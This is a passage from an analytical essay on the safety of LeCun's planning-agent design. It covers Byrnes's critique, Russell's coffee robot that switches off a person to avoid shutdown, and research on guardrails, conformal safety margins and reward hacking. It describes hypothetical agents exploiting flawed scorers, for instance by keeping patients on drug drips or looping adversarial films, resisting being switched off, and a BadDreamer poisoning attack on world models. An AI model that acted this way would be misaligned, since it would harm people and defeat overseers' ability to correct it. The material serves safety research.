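LeCun describes the social drives only briefly, so Byrnes guessed how a developer would implement them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. The developer combines the ratings into one score, which pain lowers, and trains a neural network to predict the score for any frame. The developer then freezes the network and installs it in the intrinsic cost.

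Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips. In their delirium, they repeatedly thank it for leaving the drip on. If the developer adds the ratings for interaction, joy, company and praise and subtracts the one for pain, a good dinner party might score 24 (7 + 7 + 9 + 2 − 1). The patients, who never leave, would score 39, the highest possible total.

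He thinks some failure of this kind is likely, and he sees no strong reason to expect anything better. But he does not predict this exact outcome, since an agent might avoid the drips as many people avoid addictive drugs.

Commenters suggested better scores. One proposed that before acting, the agent should predict how people today would judge the resulting future if they understood it and nobody had manipulated them. The drips would fail that test, since hardly anyone today would agree to them. Byrnes accepted that it is easy to improve on LeCun's phrases, but he wants a strong reason to believe that the agent won't want to kill us. He says that none of his own proposals provides one either.

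Another commenter suggested first training the network to predict a vast amount of video, so that it would learn a lot about human feelings before anyone rated a frame. Byrnes had assumed that developers would do this anyway. It should make the network better at recognising joy and pain in ordinary scenes, but an agent that can change the world will also encounter unusual ones.

### Two out-of-distribution problems

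A learned component is most reliable on inputs that resemble its training examples. Byrnes points out that two components of LeCun's agent would have to go beyond their examples. The frozen scorer, trained on frames that people rated, has to score whatever the agent sees or predicts later. The critic, trained on the costs the agent has recorded so far, has to evaluate plans unlike anything the agent has done.

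To show how the scorer could fail, Byrnes describes an agent that enjoys films of happy people because they trigger the scorer just as real happy people do. The agent starts editing its own films and finds that a certain image texture makes the score jump, even though nobody in the film is any happier. The texture is an *adversarial example*, an input tuned to make a network give the wrong answer, and here the network is inside the agent itself. The agent then plays the film on a loop, which does little harm at first but could become dangerous when someone wants to turn it off.

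The critic could fail when an agent can invent new technology, because many of the agent's options will then be unlike anything in history. If the critic mistakenly predicts a very low cost for one of them, the agent will strongly favor that option. It would rate the plan as a solution to every problem at once, even though people would call it an exploit.

LeCun's planner has some protection against this second failure. In his July 2026 restatement, *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes notes that in most agents of this type, a part of the reward function that has never been triggered has no influence on the agent's goals. But LeCun's planner applies the intrinsic cost directly to predicted states, so a guardrail can affect its choices before anything has triggered it. This protection ends at the planning horizon. Beyond it, a critic that has never been trained on a guardrail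 cost has little basis for predicting one. LeCun allows the critic to learn from imagined states as well as real ones, so a developer could train it on imagined accidents, but this would help only with accidents that someone had thought of.

### How a planner finds its own model's mistakes

The world model is a third learned component that can be wrong, and its errors would affect even a perfectly written guardrail. In the kitchen, the robot could choose between passing close to the person with the knife and taking a slower detour. Suppose it now considers an unfamiliar movement, a fast swing over the person's shoulder, and the world model wrongly predicts that the blade will stay well clear.

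| Movement | Task cost | True guardrail cost | Predicted guardrail cost | Predicted total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Detour | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar swing | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

The robot chooses the swing because its predicted total of 1.5 is lower than the detour's 4. A hard limit of 1 on the guardrail cost doesn't prevent this, since the predicted guardrail cost is only 0.5. Raising the guardrail's weight above 6 would make the robot choose the detour, but no weight would help if the model predicted 0 despite the danger. A margin for prediction error would help if the developer knew how large the error could be.

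A planner is more likely to choose a movement if the model underestimates its danger, because the movement looks better than it is. These mistakes are therefore more common among the movements the planner chooses than among all those it considers. If the model overestimates the danger of a safe movement, the planner discards the movement and nobody gets hurt. Considering more movements makes the problem worse. Suppose the model badly underestimates the danger of one movement in a thousand. A planner that tries ten random movements has about a 1% chance of including one of these, while a planner that tries 9,000 has a more than 99.9% chance.

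Some real planners do consider 9,000 candidates, in 30 rounds of 300. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested such planners on published world models that predict a learned description of camera images, as LeCun recommends. One task was to reach a goal behind a wall by going through a door. The researchers ran the planner's best plan after every round in a simulator. With one of the models, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. The planner's plan after round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that it had solved at some point in those 30 rounds.

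In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tried, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data reduced this failure rate on the wall task from 52% to 37%. It made no difference on a task where a robot arm moved a cube, because the planner combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model predicted wrongly. The kitchen robot's swing could also consist entirely of movements it had made before.

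These experiments measured whether a simulated agent reached its goal, not whether it hurt anyone. But a guardrail would use the same predicted states, so errors of this kind would make it less reliable too. The experiments are good evidence for the part of Byrnes's argument about search, and they show that the problem can arise without superintelligence, with a small model and a planner that searches for long enough.

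Engineers may be able to reduce this problem. Tian and colleagues trained a small extra network to infer which actions would have led to the predicted states. The planner then penalised any plan whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. On the wall task, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, and the check added at most about 3% to planning time in the systems tested. But the planner now also searches for plans that satisfy the extra network, so a stronger search might find that network's mistakes too. Attackers have often got round the defences built for image classifiers.

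*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes another remedy, which is to keep training the world model on the planner's own action sequences and what actually happens when the agent tries them. For the kitchen robot, this would require letting it make the dangerous swing, presumably in a simulator or next to a dummy.

A developer could also penalise plans for being unfamiliar. This would work roughly like the KL penalty for a language model, with the agent's own past experience in place of human text. Byrnes sees "a kernel of a promising research direction" here, but thinks the simplest versions would cripple the agent's ability to learn and to do research. By 2026 he was predicting that developers would be disappointed with the results and turn the penalty down until the problem returned. This is a serious objection to using the penalty in an AI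 scientist, but it matters much less for a machine that carries knives across a kitchen, because that job requires few novel ideas.

### A fixed cost that reads a changing description

The first commenter on Byrnes's critique pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost would read the agent's internal description of the world, a long list of numbers, rather than video frames. Byrnes replied that this might make the scorer's errors less severe but would make rating much harder. Suppose a person feels physically well but is deeply distressed. The numbers might reflect either fact, depending on what the agent was attending to, and a human rater could not tell which. He also asked how the cost could stay fixed when the description it reads keeps changing as the agent learns.

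Suppose the seventeenth number in the robot's description tracks the distance in metres from the blade to the nearest hand, and the guardrail adds a cost of 5 whenever that number falls below 0.5. As the robot keeps learning, its perception network rearranges the description, and after some months the seventeenth number tracks the width of the worktop instead. The guardrail is still immutable, as LeCun requires, but it now penalises narrow worktops rather than a blade close to a hand.

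The developer could freeze the perception network and the world model too, but then the robot could not learn to recognise a new kind of knife. If the developer kept a frozen copy of the old perception network just for the guardrail, the planner would also need an old world model to predict future states in the old description, and that model would slowly go out of date. The developer could instead retrain a small translator after each change, so that the guardrail always received the distance in metres. The guardrail's rule would then be fixed, but its meaning would depend on the translator, which is learned.

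A translator like this seems workable for distance because engineers can check its output with a tape measure. They have no comparable instrument for distress or joy, so they could not easily tell whether a translator for those had become inaccurate.

The description could also drift in a harmful direction. In LeCun's design, every module can pass on information about how small changes in it would affect the cost, and he mentions using this for learning as well as planning, including in the perception module. If a developer trained perception to lower the cost, it could easily succeed by describing dangerous scenes as safe. Fixing the cost module does not by itself prevent this, but the developer can avoid it by training perception only to support accurate predictions, which is how LeCun mostly describes the training of the world model.

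Roman Leventov, who took part in the same discussion, thought immutability was a matter of degree. In his view, an "immutable" module learns very slowly, whenever engineers release a new version. If the world model also changed slowly, the critic, the tools for inspecting the agent and people's understanding of it could all keep up. He suggested that the higher levels of the world model might have to stay nearly the same for five years at a time so that the public could get used to them. This would deal with the drift but seriously limit the agent's learning. LeCun wants an agent to correct its model whenever a prediction fails, whereas a robot on Leventov's schedule would keep making some of the same mistakes until the next release.

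Another commenter noticed that an agent can control what reaches its cost module without changing the module itself. A political leader may order an atrocity and forbid anyone to mention it in his presence. Similarly, a robot with a cost for perceiving pain could lower that cost by leaving the room when somebody cries out.

### Leventov's altruism controller

Leventov turned his replies into an essay, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). H-JEPA is the version of LeCun's world model that predicts at several levels of detail. Leventov suggests adding an "Altruism Controller" that tracks how much of each plan comes from concern for people and how much from concern for things like power and resources. Saving energy would normally dominate when the robot plans how to open a cupboard, but the happiness of the people around it should count for more when it plans its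 whole day. If a plan for the day owed an unusual amount to the pursuit of resources, the controller would make the agent replan at a higher level or have the configurator adjust the actor.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry about hunger and curiosity, since it would flag an agent's plan to take over the electricity supply to keep its battery full. It helps much less with the problem of the scorer. The controller uses the agent's own costs to tell which plans are for people's benefit, and the plan for the drugged patients is the most altruistic one available by those costs.

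Leventov also suggests adding critics trained to judge whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, science, psychology and several other subjects. He admits that people don't agree on these standards, and he isn't sure that a network could learn them from examples. Byrnes replied that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinions mattered. Leventov concedes that his design gives no guarantee, and adds that the other practical approaches to alignment don't either. He also thinks an agent torn between selfish and social drives might be safer in one respect than a perfectly obedient robot, which would obey bad people too.

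### Reading a plan before the agent acts

In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022), Ivan Vendrov was more hopeful about the design. If people could decode the planner's predicted states, they could see what the agent was about to do and stop any plan that contained a catastrophe. With an agent that goes straight from observation to action, they would have to work out its aims from its network's activity.

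Such a check would catch some of the failures that the cost module misses, but only when the world model predicts the harm. Anyone who could read the plan for the drugged patients would see the beds, straps and needles, whatever score the plan received. The check would not catch the swing with the knife, because the world model predicts no accident, and the decoded plan would show the knife arriving safely. Tian and colleagues found something similar on the wall task, where the predicted outcomes of all but one of the failing plans lay as close to the training data as a real image did.

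The plans may also be hard to read. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says the search for a solution should take place in an abstract space, not in language. A person can at least read what a language model writes while it works on a problem, but here they would have to interpret lists of numbers. Vendrov thought researchers could learn to do this by studying the network's internal circuits. One commenter objected that the world model would still be a big pile of numbers, like any other network. Another expected interpretation to be extraordinarily hard in this design and even harder in others. Vendrov seems right that a predicted state should be easier to decode than a hidden aim, but it may still not be easy enough for a safety check.

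Vendrov himself worried that a powerful agent could learn how the check works and plan around it. He also worried that if developers trained all the modules together, the world model or the configurator might start to make decisions, and the visible plan would no longer explain everything the agent did. In LeCun's fast mode, the agent acts without planning, so there is no plan to read.

He therefore expected safety to depend heavily on the people who deploy such agents: how much power they give them, how far ahead they let them plan and how carefully they check the plans. He cited a rule of thumb from computing that every extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes a system ten times more expensive. Companies would be tempted to stop improving reliability too early unless they all agreed to pay for it. He compared the work ahead to developing self-driving cars, whose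 parts engineers understand quite well but whose behaviour on real roads needs endless testing.

### The coffee robot

LeCun defended built-in safeguards three years before he published his design. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which machines would have only if somebody built it in. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) preserves the long argument that followed on Facebook.

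Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered a small mathematical example. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is a person who might switch it off first, with probability p, and there is a button that switches off the person. If the reward for coffee is 1, then

$$\text{leave the person alone: } 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{press the button: } 1$$

so the robot presses the button however small p is. It has no hatred and no survival instinct, only a wish to fetch coffee. In Russell's phrase, a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

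LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a machine without safeguards, any more than they would build a car without brakes. The example partly supports him. If pressing the button costs c, it is worth only 1 − c, and the robot leaves the person alone whenever c is greater than p. But this cost applies only to the button. If the robot could also lock the kitchen door so that nobody could reach its off switch, it would do that at no cost. Zador suggested an impenetrable force field around the switch as an alternative to killing anyone. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

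LeCun also said that the robot's instinct for self-preservation would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. That is true of an errand, but not of the agent he later proposed, whose battery and social drives would never end. An article mentioned in the debate reported him as saying that robots would not be built with human drives such as hunger and self-preservation, but his 2022 list of drives included hunger, in the form of low energy reserves. Designers do choose an agent's drives, as he argued, but this is less reassuring when he chose one that he had reportedly said robots wouldn't have.

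LeCun's comparison with laws, which he was already making in 2019, was a better argument. He said machines should be easier to correct than people or companies because developers can modify a machine's objective directly. When Russell cited Facebook's pursuit of clicks as a wrong objective in a very powerful system, LeCun replied that the company had noticed the side effects and changed the objective. Russell replied that fossil fuel companies had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and campaigned successfully against laws that would have restrained them. Facebook could correct its system because the system, unlike the fossil fuel companies, had no power to resist.

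In 2019, LeCun insisted that objectives "must be updatable" and that people must update them whenever bad effects appear. His 2022 design forbids outside changes to the intrinsic cost, so updates would have to go through the trainable critic or wait for a new version of the agent. The critic is a poor place for such updates. When LeCun suggested that powerful AI systems could help set objectives for other AI systems, much as one network judges another's output in some image generators, Yoshua Bengio replied that learned judges and critics tend to be biased. He added that training a generator against a judge that never changes fails because the generator ends up producing the same thing repeatedly. A frozen scorer in the intrinsic cost would also be a judge that never changes.

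LeCun's safeguards meet Byrnes's objection where developers can name a harm, measure it and get the world model to predict it, as they can for many of the dangers of a kitchen robot. LeCun's other answers accept that an objective will sometimes be wrong and rely on someone to limit the damage. People could add a new term to the objective, attack the machine physically, or send a specialised AI to stop it. These remedies work only if the error can still be corrected when people find it, and Byrnes rejects that assumption for agents that can foresee the correction. A defensive AI would also need a good objective. Bengio worried that there would be less warning as agents become more powerful, because they can exploit a bad objective more easily and their mistakes do more harm.

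LeCun thought such worries premature. He wrote that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, they were arguing about "the sex of angels". Three years later he had published the beginnings of a design, and Byrnes argued that researchers who proposed to engineer a new intelligent species should settle whether it would care about people before the other details. Otherwise, they might publish a way to build capable, callous agents before anyone knew how to build kind ones.

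In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, TurnTrout complained that nobody in the 2019 exchange had addressed the right question, which was how likely seeking power is to be the best strategy, given the real world and the participants' beliefs about the objectives an agent might have. Russell had described one small problem in which seeking power is the best strategy, and LeCun had pointed to terms that would change the answer, but neither estimated how often a realistic objective would give the same result as Russell's.

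## Safety limits tested on robots that plan with learned world models

By late 2026, robotics researchers had built planners with limits much like LeCun's guardrails and counted how often their robots broke those limits. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, November 2026) reports the fullest test, using a planner that parks simulated vehicles with images from an overhead camera. The planner rejects any manoeuvre that might break a limit, however well it would park the vehicle, whereas LeCun's guardrails are penalties that a large enough gain can outweigh.

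### Turning an imagined future into metres

The planner uses LeWorldModel, a JEPA that LeCun helped to develop. It turns each image into a list of numbers and predicts how the list will change if the vehicle takes certain actions. Its training includes no information about positions or dangers, so no part of the list obviously represents a collision. The researchers freeze this model and train two more networks to work with it.

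One network converts the predicted future into motion, such as how many metres the vehicle will move and how far it will turn. The other marks the parts of the current image that the vehicle must not touch, and its training penalises a missed obstacle more heavily than a false alarm. An ordinary program can then lay the predicted path over this map. It checks whether the vehicle would collide with anything, leave the permitted area or, when a tractor is pulling a trailer, jackknife (fold too sharply at the hitch).

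Because the world model is frozen, the description that the limits depend on can't drift, but the vehicle can't go on learning either.

### Setting a margin for error

The predicted path may be wrong, and planners tend to choose paths whose danger the model underestimates. Kim and colleagues therefore add a safety margin using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that bases the margin on the model's errors in earlier test runs.

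Suppose an engineer has the kitchen robot carry its knife across the room 19 times. On each run, the engineer records the largest gap between the blade's actual position and the position the world model predicted. The two largest gaps are 12 cm and 9 cm. If the next run is like the others, its largest gap is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to 20th among the 20 runs. It will exceed 9 cm only if it ranks first or second, which has a 2 in 20 chance. So there is a 90% chance that the blade will stay within 9 cm of its predicted position for the whole run. If the blade has to stay 30 cm from people's hands, the robot should accept only plans that the model predicts will keep it at least 39 cm away.

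Kim and colleagues did this with 1,000 runs and allowed a 5% chance of a miss. They gave each run c the score

$$R_c = \max_{h,d} \frac{|x_{h,d} - \hat{x}_{h,d}|}{\sigma_{h,d}}$$

Here x is the actual value, x̂ is the model's prediction, h is the time step, and d is the quantity predicted, such as position or heading. Dividing by σ, the largest error for that step and quantity in the training data, puts metres and degrees on the same scale. The researchers sorted the 1,000 scores and took the 951st, q. The margin for each quantity at each step is q times σ. Because a run's score is its largest scaled error at any step, the margins cover the whole path at once.

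The margins matter most for the trailer because a small error in the hitch angle moves the trailer's far end a long way. The trailer might therefore sweep through a wide area even when the predicted path is almost straight.

### Always keeping a way to stop

The planner also makes sure that the vehicle can stop safely. It divides each candidate plan into 0.2-second blocks. It starts with a safe plan to stop immediately, then checks whether the vehicle could safely stop after driving the first block, the first two blocks, and so on. When a check fails, it keeps the longest version that passed. If it has no safe way to stop at the start, it reports failure.

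The planner then averages the candidates, giving more weight to those that park better. The average of safe plans can be unsafe. For example, if one plan passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right, their average may hit it. The planner therefore runs the same check on the final plan. The vehicle drives one block, and the planner starts again with a new image.

### The parking results

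The researchers ran 96 trials on each of three tasks: parking a car in a simple simulator, parking a tractor and trailer in the same simulator, and parking a car in a photorealistic copy of a real car park. A trial counted as unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the area or jackknifed. It counted as successful if the vehicle avoided all of these and finished within 0.8 metres and 15 degrees of its target.

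| Planner | Car: success | Tractor and trailer: success | Photorealistic car: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Shield without error margins | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| No shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Penalty for low predicted clearance | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |

The full system had no unsafe trials in 288, though it failed to park in 33. Removing the error margins made some trials in the simple simulator unsafe. With no shield, 34.4% of the tractor-and-trailer trials were unsafe. Adding the shield turned roughly two-thirds of that share into successful parking and the rest into safe failures to park, so the limits did not make the planner less useful here.

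The penalty in the last row is the closest to LeCun's soft costs, and it left 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% of trials unsafe on the three tasks. This favours hard limits, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because that version also estimated clearance as a single learned number, whereas the other planners predicted the vehicle's motion. It also parked less often than even the planner with no shield.

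Imitation also did badly. The team fine-tuned a large NVIDIA robot model on the same parking data. It parked the car every time in scenarios replayed from its training, but only 15.6% of the time in new ones, and 77.1% of the new trials were unsafe. This supports LeCun's preference for planning over imitation, at least for a narrow skill learned from demonstrations. It is weaker evidence about the broad prior that a language model gets from imitating humans, which comes from far more varied data.

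### What the parking guarantee leaves out

The planner broke no limits in 288 trials, which is encouraging, but a planner that breaks a limit in 1% of trials would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. Kim and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a finished plan will respect its limits with at least 95% probability, but several of those assumptions don't match how the planner works.

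The proof covers the end of each block but not the time in between, when a vehicle at full speed travels 30 cm. It applies to a vehicle that carries out the whole plan, whereas the real planner replans after every block. It allows for errors in predicted motion but not errors in the map of obstacles. It also assumes the obstacles stay still, so it would not hold if a pedestrian walked behind the car.

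The planner's search could also invalidate the guarantee. Conformal prediction requires the new run to be like the test runs, which used actions recorded from an expert or an automatic controller. The tractor-and-trailer planner chooses its actions after considering 3,840 candidates in each cycle. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies to the chosen plan only if that plan meets the same requirement. In *Towards Safe World Models*, an October 2026 survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues make the general point that a model's confidence can be accurate on average but wrong for the plans a planner selects.

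The survey also warns against safety checks that share a planner's inputs. In JEPA-Shield, the network that maps obstacles uses the same frozen description of the image as the world model does. If that description omits an obstacle, both the plan and the check could miss it.

### Checking safety without measuring distance

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a planner that checks safety directly in the world model's own representation, without converting its predictions into metres. This is closer to LeCun's design. The Georgia Tech team trained a small network on images labelled as safe or unsafe to give any predicted state a safety score. They then used conformal prediction to set a passing score, η (eta), high enough to fail most of the unsafe images they had set aside for this purpose.

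To allow for errors in the world model, the planner uses *system level synthesis*, a control method that plans corrections along with the actions. If the kitchen robot used it, the plan would already specify how to steer back if the blade drifted two centimetres to the left. The states that the robot might reach then form a tube around the planned path. The planner accepts a path only if, at every step k,

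$$c(z_k) \geq \eta + \tau_k$$

where c is the safety score of the predicted state z_k and τ_k (tau) is an allowance for the width of the tube. The tube must also stay among states similar to those in the data.

The team ran three tasks in simulation, with 35 starting points and goals for each. A two-joint arm had to avoid folding too far, an arm carrying a cube had to keep its gripper below 9 cm, and a pair of arms had to lift a rope over a bump.

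| Planner | Folding arm: safe trials | Cube: safe trials | Rope: safe trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit with allowance for error | 100% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Same limit, no allowance | 100% | 30.6% | 69.4% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 54.3% |

On the cube task, the limit usually held with the allowance for error and usually failed without it. The allowance raised planning time per step only slightly, from 0.345 to 0.359 seconds. An earlier type of learned safety filter kept the folding arm safe in every trial but the cube in none, so success on one task is weak evidence of success on another.

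Nath and colleagues prove that the robot will stay inside the tube with a chosen probability. For a total risk of 10% over ten steps, they allow a 1% risk at each step. The proof assumes that the errors at each step resemble those in the calibration data, which came from expert runs. It also assumes that the planned corrections work against every error within the margin, and the planner calculates those corrections from a linear approximation of the world model. Staying inside the tube keeps the robot safe only if the safety score is right, and the score has a separate chance of missing an unsafe state.

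The guarantees are weaker than the test results. The researchers allowed a miss rate of 10% for the folding arm and the cube but 40% for the rope, so the rope's guarantee is 60% at best, despite its perfect record. Each guarantee also covers only one short plan, of ten steps for the cube and the rope, and a whole task takes many more. The team moved a real rope with two real arms, but used the basic planner without the safety limits.

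### Average, probable and worst-case harm

"Safe" can mean different things in these studies, and Wang and colleagues distinguish the main meanings. Suppose the kitchen robot's route injures someone once in a thousand trips, and the designer assigns each injury a cost of 50. The average cost is then 0.05 per trip, so the route would meet a limit of 0.1 on the average cost. It would also meet a 1% limit on the probability of injury, but not a 0.01% limit. It would fail a worst-case limit if the designer had included the circumstances of the accident among those the robot must withstand.

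Average-cost limits are common in reinforcement learning. SafeDreamer, for example, learns from imagined futures while trying to keep its average safety cost below a limit. The evidence comes mainly from simulated tasks, and according to the survey, agents with such limits can still break them while learning and exploring. Because the limit applies to the average, even an agent that stays within it may cause a rare disaster.

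The survey finds mathematical results for probability limits that hold if the model and its uncertainty estimates are correct. A 5% limit is meaningful only if violations occur in no more than 5% of cases when people use the robot. Worst-case methods can give stronger proofs, but only for disturbances up to a stated size, and they can take a lot of computation. Researchers have tested a related safety filter on a real radio-controlled car under unfamiliar disturbances.

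JEPA-Shield and the Georgia Tech planner combine two of these ideas. They set a worst-case limit by requiring a plan to be safe for every error within a margin, and they estimate the probability that the real error will fall within that margin. This seems a sensible compromise, because a margin wide enough for every conceivable error would probably stop a robot from moving.

None of these methods deals with someone who deliberately corrupts the world model. The survey describes attacks that mislead a planner by corrupting its predictions. In one, BadDreamer, attackers added a rider to training videos but left the rider out of the footage of what happened next. The driving model learned to omit a clearly visible rider from its predictions, and a system trained to drive with that model planned routes that did not avoid the rider. The researchers did not test whether a vehicle would crash, but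 a guardrail that relied on the predicted future would have had no rider to protect.

### A limit learned from a person's judgement

Each limit so far began as a rule that an engineer could write down. Nobody has such a rule for LeCun's social drives, and the obvious alternative is to learn the limit from people's judgements. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, July 2026) tried this with a car-racing game. The hazards were still physical, at first grass and then potholes and other cars, but the agent received no rule about them. It had to learn from a person what was dangerous and how much speed to give up to avoid it.

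Their method, DROPJ, has four steps:

1. The researchers train a world model on recordings of 600 drives, some of them unsafe.
2. A person drives inside the world model for about five minutes and deliberately makes mistakes, which can't hurt anyone.
3. The person watches 500 pairs of short clips from those drives and says whether each clip is safe. If both are, the person chooses the better one. A reward model learns from the answers.
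4. The agent drives in the original game by planning with the world model and the reward model.

The third step records why the person preferred a clip. If one clip is safe and the other isn't, the safe clip gets a label of 1. If both are safe and the person simply likes one better, it gets 0.75. The reward model treats the label as the probability that the first clip is better:

$$P(\text{first clip is better}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

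where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. A label of 0.75 corresponds to a difference in reward of about 1.1. A label of 1 has no such ceiling, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart.

The answers took about 66 minutes, compared with 59 for preferences without reasons. In ten test drives, the agent spent significantly less time on the grass than agents trained on preferences alone. It slowed down for bends that the others took too fast, but it scored lower than the best of them. Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a proof that their labels make the reward model put safety first, but it shows only that safety answers influence training more strongly. The planner still adds up rewards, so enough progress along the track could outweigh a moment on the grass. This soft penalty comes with no guarantee like those for parking or the rope.

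When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car still mostly kept off the grass. Wrong answers about safety did much more damage. The car's driving held up at first but broke down once more than 15% of those answers were wrong. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass made little difference, but changing both made the car drive much worse, probably because the reward model had learned to score grey above green. This is a small, harmless case of the out-of-distribution failure that Byrnes expects from a learned scorer.

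The limit also depended on whose answers the agent learned from. A second person almost always agreed with the first about which clips were safe, but was more relaxed about driving close to the edge of the road. The agent trained on the second person's answers also stayed off the grass, but drove near the edge more often.

Giving the hazards different priorities had side effects. Reducing the importance of avoiding other cars made the agent hit more of them, and the collisions pushed it into potholes it would otherwise have missed. Even lowering a label from 1 to 0.98 could visibly change the balance between hazards, because a label of 0.98 corresponds to a difference in reward of only about 3.9, while a label of 1 sets no upper limit on that difference. Someone weighing honesty against kindness in this way would struggle to predict the result.

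### How far this supports LeCun

These experiments support an important part of LeCun's claim by showing that a robot that checks its plans against fixed limits can be much safer than one that doesn't, even when it learns its world model from images. But the most successful versions go beyond the design he published in 2022 by using hard limits and measured margins for error, and JEPA-Shield adds a backup manoeuvre. A developer could build all of these into an objective-driven agent.

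The limits worked on hazards that someone had named in advance. The parking team knew that trailers can jackknife, so they included a check for it. An error margin can't help with a hazard that no limit covers. Wang and colleagues point out that a limit on collisions alone would not cover excessive force, spills, dropped objects or unsafe movement around people.

The researchers could also measure what they wanted to prevent. Conformal prediction compares a prediction with what really happened, and a simulator records exactly where a trailer went. There is no such record of distress, so a developer could compare a network's estimates of it with people's ratings, but the margin would then show only how far the estimates differ from the ratings. It would not show whether the raters were wrong or had never seen a similar scene.

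The backup manoeuvre also relies on the fact that a stationary vehicle in a car park is usually safe, so the planner can always aim to stop. An agent running a power grid or caring for a patient may have no equally harmless way to stop.

The parking planner also plans only five or six seconds ahead, so the tests provide no evidence about the long-range planners that worry Byrnes most.

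## What theorems and experiments show about imperfect rewards

Byrnes's objection to both designs depends on the general claim that an agent that pursues an imperfect reward well enough will do something its designer would hate. Some researchers have tried to prove versions of this claim, and others have looked for signs of it in trained language models.

### When two rewards disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise a *proxy*, a reward that stands in for what the designer really wants. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

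$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Here J is a policy's expected total reward. If training moved an agent from π to π′, the expected proxy reward would rise while the expected true reward fell.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the robot may still neglect the kitchen, but it can never get a higher score by cleaning a set of rooms that the owner values less.

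Rounding can be harmless too. If the three rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, higher than cleaning the kitchen alone.

But these safe cases assume that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Learning agents often act partly at random, and that is enough to bring the problem back. Two policies illustrate this for the proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom, when every room is worth 1 to the owner.

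| Policy | Proxy score | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic and nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the attic 99% of the time and the kitchen every time | 0.99 | 1.99 |

The proxy favours the first policy by a hundredth of a point, while the owner would prefer the second by almost a whole room. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. If an agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is safe in their sense only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing, so an agent can change those frequencies slightly to trade a little of one thing for a lot of another. The problem remains even among policies that score well on the proxy.

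The theorem is strong, but the standard it concerns is very strict. It shows that there is a pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order, but not that training would ever move from the better policy to the worse one, or that the loss would be large. A robot that maximised the proxy in the table would still clean the attic and the bedroom, which is two-thirds of what the owner wanted. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and suggest studying proxies that are safe with high probability or under limited optimisation.

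Another theorem shows that for any finite list of policies, at least one proxy differs meaningfully from the true reward and still can't be hacked. A robot limited to a dozen approved routines would therefore have a better chance of being safe than one that can invent its own. A hard limit on what an agent may do also removes policies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it removes the right ones.

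The theorem is compatible with Byrnes's belief that a safe reward probably exists. Skalse and colleagues cite Leike and colleagues, who showed that some reward function can, in principle, make any desired behaviour the best available. But a designer can't assume that a reward close to that function is good enough. Skalse and colleagues also cite a study by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some cases, the true reward rose along with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed, so good early results gave no warning of the collapse.

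### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A reward that is only slightly wrong can produce the worst possible result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves this for the mistake of rewarding a step towards a goal as if the step were valuable in itself.

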